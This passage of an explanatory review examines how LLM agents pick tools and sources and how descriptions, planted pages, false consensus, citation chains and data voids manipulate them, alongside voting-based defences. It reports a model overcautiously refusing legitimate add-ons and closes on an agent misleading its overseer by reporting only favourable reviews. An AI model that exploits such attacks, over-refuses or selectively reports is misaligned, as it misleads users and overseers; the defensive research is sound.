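Here K is the number of tools and Pᵢ is the share of requests that go to tool i. If one tool out of five gets 60% of the requests and the others get 10% each, δ is 0.40, meaning that 40% of the requests would have to move to make the split even. They calculated δ once for the tools and once for the positions in the list, because order affects the choice of tools as well as search results. The average of the two values was between 0.25 and 0.38 for every model.

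Most of the models favoured the same tools. The best predictor of their choices was how closely a tool's description resembled the user's request, but the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation. Replacing descriptions with random text changed the choices more than replacing names did.

Familiarity from training also affected the choice of tool. Blankenstein and colleagues continued training a small model on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection service. That service's share of requests rose from 0.6% to 12.2% in the first third of the training, then only to 12.8% by the end. This was still below the 20% it would get from an even split, so exposure was only one of the causes.

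If five services are equivalent, an agent that always calls the same one does the job as well as an agent that varies its choice, so an uneven split isn't irrational for the user. The harm falls mainly on the other four providers. Users are harmed when the tools differ in quality and the agent is attracted by features that have nothing to do with how well they work.

### Descriptions written to be chosen

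Providers can take advantage of this because they write the descriptions. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of the same tool and edited the description of one. With several edits combined, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited copy more than 11 times as often as the original. Across ten models, the most effective single type of edit was an unsupported claim that the tool was superior. Models correctly used the copy with such a claim in 82% of cases and the unedited copy in 7%. Claiming that someone maintained the tool gave a smaller advantage, 62% to 31%, and changing the tone had almost no effect.

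The two copies worked identically, so these edits didn't stop the models from completing the task. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested what happens when the praised tool is worse. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, and praise that contained no checkable information. When the tools were equally capable, praise raised the praised tool's share of selections from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. A factual specification, such as a forecast's resolution, made nano more likely to choose a tool, but by less than the full set of praise did.

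Praise never led either model to choose a tool that didn't cover the necessary region or language, but it sometimes led them to choose one whose numerical limit was too small for the task. It raised nano's rate of choosing such a tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. In one task, the user had a 300 MB file and one of the two tools could handle only 5 MB. Nano chose that tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. Wang separated numerical limits from the other kinds only after seeing the data, but nano showed the same pattern on applications held back for a final test. Mini never chose the unsuitable tool in that test.

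Ordinary differences in design can matter as much as sales language. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested how five models from 2026 chose among tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside programs. They changed one part of a tool's listing at a time and found that the list of inputs had the largest and most consistent effect. Models usually preferred a tool with several separate inputs to one that bundled them together. Renaming an email tool's recipient field to something that seemed to ask for an ID number cut the tool's share of selections to 1–10%, while a plain synonym left it at 35–51%.

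Blankenstein and colleagues had found that inputs mattered least. The results may differ because they scrambled the explanations of the inputs, whereas Li and colleagues changed the inputs' names and structure. Li and colleagues also tested newer models.

An agent that has only an email address can reasonably avoid a tool that seems to need an ID number. In Li and colleagues' tests, when the user asked to copy someone in on an email and only one of two tools could do it, all five models chose that tool every time. But when the capable tool also had the misleadingly labelled recipient field, three of the models chose it only 53–67% of the time, so the label sometimes outweighed the user's stated requirement.

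### Reducing the effect of descriptions

Wang tried presenting each tool's limits in labeled fields instead of sentences. The table shows how often each model chose the tool that could do the job when the tools differed in a numerical limit. The results for mini cover only two applications.

| Format | nano, no praise | nano, praise on the weaker tool | mini, no praise | mini, praise on the weaker tool |
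|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 84% | 49% | 100% | 79% |
| Labeled fields | 88% | 75% | 100% | 75% |

Listing a tool's limits as fields removed much of the effect of praise on nano but didn't help mini. Both models did best when there was no praise to read, so Wang recommends that tool directories hide sales text from agents and list limits as fields. The directories would also have to verify the fields, since a provider could exaggerate a limit as easily as it could praise itself.

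In earlier exploratory tests with five models, a "sponsored" label made four of them choose the promoted tool less often, by 26 to 34 points. A warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners clearly affected only one model. Providers have little reason to leave out praise voluntarily, since each gains by adding it whatever its rivals do. If all of them add it, however, none has an advantage.

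To reduce this bias, Blankenstein and colleagues have a small model list the tools that can handle the request, and then a program, rather than the agent, picks one of them at random. This cut GPT-4.1 mini's combined bias from 0.380 to 0.094. In a separate test, 99.6% of the tools the small model listed could do the job, though it missed 11% of the suitable ones. Praise could still help a tool get onto the list, but it would not affect the random pick.

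Random choice is a fair rule for equivalent tools, but if one weather service is right 95% of the time and another 80%, choosing between them at random gives the right forecast only 87.5% of the time. In all four studies of tools, the agent based its choice on text alone, with no record of how well each tool had worked before. An agent with such a record could choose the better service, and a provider couldn't improve that record by rewriting its tool's description.

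## How outsiders change what an agent finds

Tool providers write the descriptions that agents read before choosing a tool, and anyone with a website can publish pages that agents read after a search. Suppose a company charges homeowners £150 to submit a heat pump grant application that they could submit themselves for free. It wants agents to recommend its service, so it plants several web pages for them to find.

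Planted pages have no effect unless the search engine returns them, the agent reads them and the agent believes them. For example, if they appear for 10% of relevant queries, and the agent reads them half of those times and believes them 30% of the times it reads them, they change 1.5% of answers. Laboratory tests usually put planted pages directly into the results, so they measure only the later steps. Most real attackers should expect much lower success rates than these tests report, except on topics where a search engine has little else to return.

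### Planted pages in a controlled test

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchGEO, a test that measures how often agents recommend an invented product or service that an attacker is promoting. Its 44 questions are split evenly between health, finance, law and consumer technology. The agents search mostly through Google results that the researchers saved in advance, and in the attack cases fabricated pages replace either the top result or the top three. Each of 13 models answered every question once without an attack and once under each of six attack conditions, giving 308 cases per model.

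An attack counted as successful if the agent recommended the attacker's product, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional". Without an attack, no model recommended any of these products.

| Attack | What the researchers planted | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands | Invisible text telling the agent to list the product | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden evidence | Invisible text reporting made-up findings | 2.4% | 18.2% |
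| Mismatched snippet | A snippet praising the product, for a page that never mentions it | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority | One page that seems to come from an institution or expert | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| False consensus | Three pages of different kinds that agree without citing one another | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | An apparent authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

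Across all six conditions, the attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has led models to refuse commands they find in web pages, but forged authority and false consensus contain no commands. They only provide evidence from which the model draws the conclusion the attacker wants.

The most resistant models resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. Attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 0.8% of the time. It usually searched only once and probably relied more on information from its training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched the most, almost five times per question, but attacks on it succeeded 9.1% of the time.

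Smaller models usually did worse than larger ones from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had a rate of 12.5%. Chen and colleagues warn that people on cheaper plans may have weaker protection without knowing it. However, 18 attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro but failed against Gemini 3 Flash.

Success rates also miss smaller effects. The researchers scored each answer from 0, if it matched a reference answer, to 1, if it fully adopted the attacker's claim. In 15.0% of the citation-chain cases where the attack counted as a failure, it still moved the score by at least 0.3. For instance, the homeowner's agent might mention the £150 service as one reasonable option without recommending it.

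### Why agreement is persuasive

False consensus works because agreement between independent sources really is strong evidence. An agent that is 25% sure of a claim gives it odds of 1 to 3. Each independent source that makes the claim multiplies those odds:

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

Here L is how many times more likely a source is to make the claim if the claim is true than if it is false. The agent starts with odds of 1 to 3 that the claim is true. If three independent sources make the claim and L is 3 for each, the odds become 27 to 3, so the agent should be 90% sure. If two of the sources copied the third, the agent should multiply by 3 only once, which makes the odds 3 to 3, so it should be 50% sure.

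An agent seldom knows whether pages are independent, and even slight doubt about this should make it much less confident in a claim they share. Suppose a source makes the claim 60% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, so L is still 3. The table shows how confident an agent that started at 25% should be after reading three pages that agree.

| What the agent thinks about the three pages | Confidence afterwards |
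|---|---|
| Certainly independent | 90% |
| 10% chance that they copy one source | 76% |
| 10% chance that one attacker planted all three | 48% |
| Certainly copies of one source | 50% |
| Certainly planted by one attacker | 25% |

The calculation assumes that an attacker would publish the pages whether or not the claim was true, so pages known to be planted are not evidence either way. A 10% suspicion matters so much because three independent sources would all make the same false claim only 0.8% of the time. When a false claim appears on three pages, it is usually because the pages were copied or planted.

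Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages for Gemini 3 Flash. When the pages seemed to come from different sources, the manipulation's success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single page that appeared to come from an institution made almost no difference. Gemini was right to discount exact repetition, but it gave too much weight to pages that only looked independent.

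Citation chains worked at least as well as false consensus on 11 of the 13 models. They should be less convincing than three separate sources, because the review and the forum post both depend on the apparent authority. The models seem to have treated a citation as confirmation, though it is a sign that two pages share an origin.

### Where the page appears in the results

Chen and colleagues also moved the planted pages within the ten results. With three pages in false consensus, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's product 77.3% of the time when the pages were at the top, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. For citation chains, the rates were 69.0%, 64.3% and 65.1% in the same order. None of these differences is statistically clear. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, by contrast, putting a misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by as much as 66 percentage points.

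The results probably differ mainly because the two experiments gave agents different amounts of text. SearchGEO's search tool returns the text of most pages with their snippets, so an agent can read a planted page wherever it appears. Xiao and Yu's agents had only three tool calls, so the order of the documents helped determine what they read. The order mattered little to most models that received every document at once.

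The SearchGEO comparison is also small, with one model and about 44 cases per position, so it could easily miss a difference of 15 points. It tested only positions on the first page of results, and an agent will rarely see a page that ranks fiftieth. The company with the £150 service would still gain by ranking first if the homeowner's agent opens only one or two pages.

### Text that only an agent sees

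A web page can contain text that a program reads but a browser doesn't display. In SearchGEO, such hidden text seldom worked when it was written as a command. On Gemini 3 Flash, it succeeded 18.2% of the time when it looked like a research finding, compared with 2.3% when the same text was written as a command.

A website could go further and send AI agents a different page from the one people get. SearchGEO doesn't test this, and its low rates for hidden text may not apply, because the agent's version could look like an ordinary article. It could also be one of three pages that agree, which would give the agent the same evidence as a false consensus. Checking the answer would also be harder, since a homeowner who clicked on the agent's citation would find a harmless page and might assume that the agent had misread it.

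### One unreliable page among real ones

In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who used code that ChatGPT had found on an unreliable GitHub page. The code exposed the developer's private key, leading to a loss of about $2,500. To see how often agents might come across such pages, the researchers examined 8,933 highly ranked search results and classed 4.3% as content farms or similar low-quality sites. They also asked an agent 1,000 yes-or-no questions about health. Turning on search changed 46 of its answers, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

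The main experiment, first run in September 2025, tested 17 models on 300 ordinary requests. The search tool returned five real pages followed by one unreliable page that a language model had written. That page might contain misinformation, an advertisement, biased material, harmful advice or a command to the agent.

The highest success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest setup, where a program ran one search and passed the results to the model. The rate fell to 77.8% when GPT-4.1-mini could search up to three times, and to 57.4% in a deep research system. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 4.6% when it could choose its own searches. Across all 17 models, the average was 63.1% in the simplest setup and 49.3% when the models could choose their searches.

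These rates are much higher than SearchGEO's, even though there was only one bad page and it came last. This is partly because the researchers kept a request only if the unreliable page misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, and real results alone did not. The planted claims also concerned events after the models' training, so the models had little knowledge to check them against. Many of the models were also older.

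When Dong, Guo and colleagues forced GPT-4.1-mini to make nine searches instead of three, the attack's success rate fell from 49.9% to 36.7%. But the unreliable page appeared only in the first search, so every later search returned only real pages. Extra searching would reduce the success rate less if the attacker had also written pages for the likely follow-up questions. SearchGEO allows for this by also planting pages in the results of related queries.

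### Warnings, filters and refusals

Dong, Guo and colleagues found that reminding agents about unreliable websites did little to protect them. Having a separate model remove suspicious pages before the agent saw them worked better. This filter cut the attacks' success rate by about half, although it caught only 44.2% of the bad pages. The filter was GPT-4.1-mini, the model that did worst as an agent. So the model often relied on unreliable pages when answering questions, even though it could recognize many of them when that was its only task.

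Chen and colleagues gave three models a longer warning, with instructions to rank sources by reliability, check that web addresses were genuine, look for two or three independent sources and treat all web content as possibly hostile. They also tested the models inside OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with its own standard instructions and tools. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model | No defence | Warning | Inside OpenClaw |
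|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

On Gemini 3 Flash, the warning stopped every hidden-text attack, but false consensus still worked 54.5% of the time and citation chains 68.2%. Three planted pages can seem to satisfy an instruction to find several independent sources. OpenClaw roughly halved the success of forged authority on DeepSeek V4 Flash but raised it from 27.3% to 59.1% on Gemini. The researchers did not determine which part of OpenClaw caused this. Developers therefore have to test a defence with the model that will use it.

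Having a model review its own answer is a weak check. After successful attacks on consumer technology questions, models rated the credibility of their own answers at an average of 0.61 out of 1. A separate model that had no information about the attack rated the same answers at 0.30.

An agent that trusts too little can also avoid being fooled, but it may reject real information too. Chen and colleagues asked two models to recommend "skills", which are add-ons that let the OpenClaw agent do new things, such as book travel or run a payroll. Given ten sets of real search results with no planted pages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave a useful answer, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well. When planted pages promoted an invented skill, Claude rejected it every time, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it every time and gave the user a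 command to install it.

GPT-5.4-mini had resisted over 99% of the attacks in the main test. It has plenty of information about established password managers and investment funds but probably very little about new add-ons, which fits the idea that its resistance came from memory. Its performance on familiar products therefore poorly predicted how it would respond to unfamiliar ones. The newer GPT-5.5 accepted invented skills in 16 of 18 cases across three skill collections, while Claude accepted none.

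Claude's excessive caution was fairly narrow. It didn't wrongly reject anything in 11 checks on another agent and on ordinary developer tools. When the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so the skill would only read information, Claude stopped rejecting the product, though it still withheld a useful answer in three of them.

### Attacks that adapt

An attacker whose page fails to mislead an agent can write another one. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a language model that writes false documents, learns which ones misled a search agent and revises its methods over three rounds. The search agent receives descriptions of the attacker's known methods. The researchers tested five models on three sets of 100 questions, each requiring several facts to answer, and inserted the false documents directly into the search results.

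An attack counts as successful if the agent uses the false evidence or gives up because it can't reconcile the documents. The table compares the adaptive attack with two fixed ones. The range for the adaptive attack covers the three rounds.

| Attack | Success before the defence was updated | Success after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing facts in real documents | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| False documents written for each question | 55.7% | 37.5% |
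| Adaptive attack | 64.2–74.6% | 60.5–64.9% |

The updated defence weakened the adaptive attack much less than it weakened the stronger fixed attack. But most of the adaptive attack's success came from making agents give up. In the last round after the update, averaged across the published results, agents facing the adaptive attack used the false evidence in about 17% of cases and gave up in about 48%. The stronger fixed attack was better at making agents believe something false, since they used its false evidence in about 51% of cases before the update and 24% after it.

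Giving up can be a reasonable response to contradictory documents. The homeowner would be better off if the agent reported that its sources conflicted than if it recommended the £150 service. But giving up still helps an attacker who only wants to stop people from learning the truth, because agents answered 68–93% of the questions correctly without an attack.

### Topics that few others write about

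The easiest way to have a page retrieved is to write about a topic nobody else has covered, which researchers call a data void. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Thomas Germain explains that he tested this by publishing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article cited a made-up contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then repeated his claim to be a champion, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*.

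Gizmodo also points out that Google's data showed essentially no search interest in the subject. The stunt therefore showed that one obscure page can change what chatbots report when no other pages cover the subject, but not that it could do so for a well-covered one. Germain could not have changed the grant amount chatbots report as easily, because the government and many installers publish it.

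Propaganda networks are a more serious case, and researchers disagree about how much they have achieved. The Moscow-based Pravda network has about 150 websites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It mostly republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Some researchers concluded that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web so that its claims would get into training data and search results.

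Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim only to call it disinformation. In their own test, they repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions from Britain and Switzerland and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all of those citing a Pravda site came from Microsoft's Copilot.

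All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from narrow questions that closely matched the network's stories. None came from the three questions about widely debunked claims, though an even spread across questions would have given about eight. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they could find little else. If grooming were the cause, they argue, it would have affected the broader questions too.

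Alyukov and colleagues' results are good evidence against a general influence on chatbots' answers, but they don't rule out deliberate manipulation. A propagandist who set out to fill data voids would produce the same pattern, and the researchers accept that someone can create a void artificially. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread across fringe sites until AI systems pick it up, sometimes by accident and sometimes as its authors intended.

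GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) later tested data voids directly, asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers. Claude did so in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers.

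One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from reporting no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense and reported finding no independent confirmation. The homeowner could use an answer like Claude's, even though it repeats the claim.

GDI also had Claude answer 34 questions with and without 191 sites blocked. Those sites appeared in the results for 30 questions without the block and for one with it. But Claude agreed with the claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to be meaningful. Blocking known propaganda sites may do little if other sites carry the same stories, though this test is too small to confirm that.

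### What the questions assume

How researchers word their questions also affects the results. In a study described by Euronews (2026), the British think tank Demos took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organization that poses as a human rights group. According to a Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported the claims, 31% used them without saying where they came from, and 52% rebutted them.

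The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that Demos didn't show that Russia had designed the websites to influence AI models, but accepts that chatbots sometimes go along with leading questions about made-up stories. A five-language test reported by Odessa Journal gives some support to the point about leading questions. Chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in about 25% of answers to manipulative questions and just over 10% of answers to neutral ones. Even the lower figure is substantial, and people who have already seen a false story may well ask leading questions about it.

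The evidence of intent is better in the case of the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company. Bloomberg obtained 73 of its internal documents, which InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarizes. They describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots with about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany and with websites that resemble Wikipedia. The company built at least three of these websites before a hosting provider blocked them. The documents don't show that any chatbot's answer changed as a result.

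Chatbots can also handle propaganda better than search engines do. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

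Breaking news is harder because it can briefly create a data void about even a famous person. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video probably made with AI falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. An agent that searches soon after such a video appears may find many pages about the candidate but few that address the accusation, and some of those may only repeat it.

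## Combining sources so that a few cannot decide the answer

Warnings and filters depend on a model recognizing a bad page. Other defences limit how much any one page can affect the answer, so they can work even when a bad page goes unnoticed.

### One vote per page

Normally a model reads all the retrieved pages together, so one planted page can change how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question separately from each page. A program then combines the answers. For a multiple-choice question, it counts them.

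Suppose the homeowner's agent retrieves ten pages about the grant. Seven give this year's amount, two give last year's and one gives something else. An attacker who wants last year's amount to win does best to replace pages that gave this year's, because each replacement takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. Replacing one page changes the vote from 7–2 to 6–3, and replacing two makes it 5–4, so the answer is safe from any two planted pages. Replacing three makes the vote 4–5 and changes the answer to last year's amount.

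In general, an attacker cannot change the answer if its lead is more than twice the number of pages replaced. Xiang and colleagues state the same condition in terms of the honest pages that remain. Among those pages, the answer's lead must exceed the number of planted pages. If the remaining pages vote 5–2, two planted pages cannot change the answer, but if they vote 4–2, three can. Even when the attacker cannot change the answer, the honest pages may be wrong.

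Counting is harder when answers are free text, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, drops those that appear in too few answers, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. In a test on open-ended news questions with ten search results, a small model answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38% of the questions, the answer was provably correct whatever a single planted page contained. Under two actual attacks, accuracy was 72%, compared with 5% and 16% without the defence. The proven figure is lower because it allows for the worst possible page, and these attacks were much weaker than that.

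### Giving some pages more weight

RobustRAG treats all pages alike, although it is harder to get a planted page to the top of the search results than to the bottom. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) takes rank into account. It also answers from each page separately, but a second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. A program finds the largest set of pages that don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked pages. The main model reads that set in full and writes the final answer.

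The method would remove every planted page if the contradiction check were perfect, most pages were honest, and the honest pages all agreed. It still worked in simulations where about three in ten pages were planted and the check wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs as contradictory and missed 20–40% of real contradictions.

The table shows how GPT-4o-mini performed with ten search results, one of which contained planted commands. The question columns show the percentage answered correctly, and the biography columns show a quality score out of 100.

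| Method | Questions, no attack | Planted page first | Planted page last | Biographies, no attack | Planted page first | Planted page last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

RobustRAG does poorly on biographies because a list of keywords loses most of what a long answer needs.

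With 50 results there are too many possible sets to compare. Shen and colleagues instead draw 20 random pairs of pages, favouring high-ranked ones, and apply the contradiction check to the answers from those pairs. If planted pages hold a share η of the total weight, a pair is free of them with probability p = (1 − η)², and

chance that at least half the pairs are clean ≥ 1 − exp(−2 × 20 × (p − ½)²)

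In their experiments, each page had 10% less weight than the one above it. The table applies the formula to those weights.

| Planted pages among 50 | Share of weight | Chance that a pair is clean | Guaranteed chance that at least half are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 20 | 4% | 93% | 99.9% |
| Top one | 10% | 81% | 98% |
| Top two | 19% | 65% | 62% |
| Top three | 27% | 53% | 3% |

The true chances are higher than the minimums in the last column. Even so, the formula underestimates the risk from a planted page in first place. In a test with a small model, that page was among the selected sources for 61.4% of questions, compared with 0.8% when it ranked last. A likely reason is that many honest pages didn't contain the answer. The program discards replies of "I don't know", which leaves the planted page with a larger share of the votes.

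Search rank is only a rough guide to accuracy. If an agent knew how often each source was right, it could weight the sources by multiplying the odds for those that agree. Suppose the official grants page is right 95% of the time (odds of 19 to 1) and each installer's site 70% of the time (7 to 3). If only two amounts are possible and the sources are independent, the official page should outweigh three installers who agree on the other amount, because their combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. Four installers should outweigh the official page, because their combined odds are about 29.6 to 1. But if the agent mistook a fake government page for the official one, the fake page would also outweigh three honest installers.

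### Filtering by meaning

Two newer methods do not generate a separate answer for each page. One of them, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then forms every possible group of a given size and chooses the group closest to a majority of the others. This works only if most groups contain no planted text. For example, ten texts make 45 pairs. If two texts are planted, 28 pairs are clean, which is a majority, but if three are planted, only 21 are clean. With 20% of the texts planted, the method answered 71% of one set of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time.

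The theorem limits how far planted texts can shift the combined meaning, but it does not guarantee the answer. For example, two pages that differ only in the grant amount may have almost the same embedding.

In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measure how each document changes the internal state of a small separate model, and keep the documents whose effects are closest to the majority's. They prove that this removes every planted document if most documents are honest and the planted ones have sufficiently different effects. A user can't easily check the second condition. With six honest documents and four planted ones, attacks succeeded more often than the system answered correctly.

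### Too few useful pages

All these guarantees hold only if the number of planted pages stays within a limit. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary low-quality sites. If such sites appeared independently at the 4.3% rate that Dong, Guo and colleagues found, fewer than 1% of searches would return three or more of them among ten results. But an attacker who plants several pages for the same query can easily exceed the limit.

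When sources vote on an answer, the number of honest pages that contain the correct one matters more than the total number of pages. Shen and colleagues found the correct answer, word for word, in only 19–31% of the results they retrieved, depending on the set of questions. They had only the search engine's snippets, so the full pages probably contained it more often. But if two or three of ten results contain the correct answer, three planted pages can win or tie the vote.

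RobustRAG's keyword rule has a similar weakness. In the tests on short answers, it kept a keyword that appeared in at least three answers or at least a fifth of the answers that weren't "I don't know", whichever was fewer. If four honest pages and one planted page give answers, the threshold is one answer, so the rule keeps the attacker's keyword even if only the planted page supports it. In a data void, the planted page may give the only answer. An agent could guard against this by requiring a minimum number of answers and otherwise telling the user that it found too few sources.

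The same problem arises when the facts needed to answer a question are on different pages, even if many pages cover the subject. Suppose the homeowner asks whether a certain heat pump qualifies for the grant. One page lists the efficiency rules and another gives the pump's efficiency, so neither page alone is enough to answer the question. If a planted page claims that the pump qualifies, its answer is the only one counted in the vote.

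Quan and colleagues compared the two kinds of question using three small models and three attacks, each with one planted document in ten. The ranges cover all three models and, for attack success, all three attacks.

| Method | Accuracy without attack, mostly one fact | Attack success, mostly one fact | Accuracy without attack, several facts | Attack success, several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
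| No defence | 69–78% | 29–57% | 71–76% | 49–65% |
| RobustRAG | 63–67% | 6–18% | 55–57% | 19–40% |
| RAGSentinel | 63–71% | 3–6% | 61–69% | 6–11% |

RAGSentinel works better because the model still reads the remaining documents together. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a complex question into single-fact questions and voting on each answer. The homeowner's agent could first look up the efficiency rules and then the pump, though a wrong result in the first vote would mislead the rest of the search.

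### What distrust costs

Answering from ten pages separately takes ten extra model calls. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an undefended system in its developers' tests. With ten pages and a small model, ReliabilityRAG raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. The delay hardly matters for one question, but a research agent that ran 20 searches this way would make 200 extra calls.

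Defences can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. RAGSentinel lowered average accuracy across three models and three sets of questions from 76% to 70%. With one planted document, it raised accuracy from 49% to 66%. It improves average accuracy only if attackers reach more than about a quarter of questions. For ReliabilityRAG with GPT-4o-mini, that threshold is about 2%, based on the question results above. Both thresholds should be lower where an answer chosen by an attacker would do more harm than an ordinary mistake.

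Much of the loss comes from rejecting honest sources. RAGSentinel passes on at most half of the documents, so if one document in ten is planted, it discards at least four honest ones. Majority rules are especially risky after a fact changes. If the government has just changed the grant amount and nine installers' pages still show the old one, those nine pages form the largest consistent set. ReliabilityRAG would discard the official page even if it ranked first, because it uses rank only to break ties.

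Some questions also have no single right answer. Shen and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect several large sets of consistent pages, then present each view or ask the user what they meant.

### Pages with a common origin

A vote counts every page as separate evidence, even if several pages copied one source or came from one attacker, as in the false-consensus attacks that Chen and colleagues tested. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes duplicates, groups similar documents and drops groups that look coordinated, with no extra calls to the language model. It becomes less reliable when an attacker plants only a few documents, because they may not form a recognizable group. It can also reject honest documents that closely resemble one another, such as ten council websites that quote the same government notice.

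Other methods trace an answer back to its sources after the model has written it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats this as a separate stage. Finding the pages behind a wrong answer may come too late to help the first user, but it can protect later ones.

An agent could also count one vote per owner instead of one per page. RobustRAG can already give a group of pages a single vote, though it groups pages that are next to each other in the ranking. Grouping them by owner would make the guarantee depend on the number of hostile owners, and the Pravda network's 150 or so websites would share one vote. But this leaves fewer votes, and if four owners vote 3 to 1, replacing one of them can produce a tie. Owners can also hide their connections by registering sites under different names, so an agent would need better evidence that sites are independent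 than their different web addresses.

### The value of a source that may be a copy

Suppose one source has left the agent 90% sure of the grant amount, and the homeowner is about to sign a contract. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −15 and abstaining 0, so the agent should answer only if it is at least 94% sure. It can consult another source that is right 90% of the time, but that source may have copied the one it has already read. A copy agrees whether or not the amount is correct. If c is the chance that it is a copy, the value of consulting it is

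VoI = max(0, 0.66 − 1.26 × c)

| Chance of a copy | Confidence if the sources agree | Value of consulting it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 97.7% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 96.7% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 94.0% | 0.03 |
| 100% | 90.0% | 0 |

A less accurate source can therefore be the better choice. One that is right 80% of the time and certain to be independent is worth 0.42, slightly more than the source that is right 90% of the time but has a 20% chance of being a copy.

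Finding out where a page got its information is also valuable. If there is a 50% chance that the 90% source is a copy, consulting it is worth only 0.03. An agent that could first check would rely on the source only if it was independent, which raises the average value to 0.33. The agent should therefore trace the page's origin if the effort, measured on the same scale, is less than 0.30.

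## What an overseer sees when the agent selects the evidence

An agent that weighs its sources well can still mislead the person it works for, because that person usually sees only what the agent passes on. Suppose the homeowner asks an agent to vet a heat pump installer, and the agent finds six good reviews and four complaints about leaks. If it reports only the good reviews, every sentence in its report is true, but the homeowner will think better of the installer than the evidence justifies.

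A homeowner who knew that the agent leaves out complaints could take that into account. So how much the agent's selection of evidence misleads an overseer depends on what the overseer knows about how the agent selects it.

### Why silence should count as bad news

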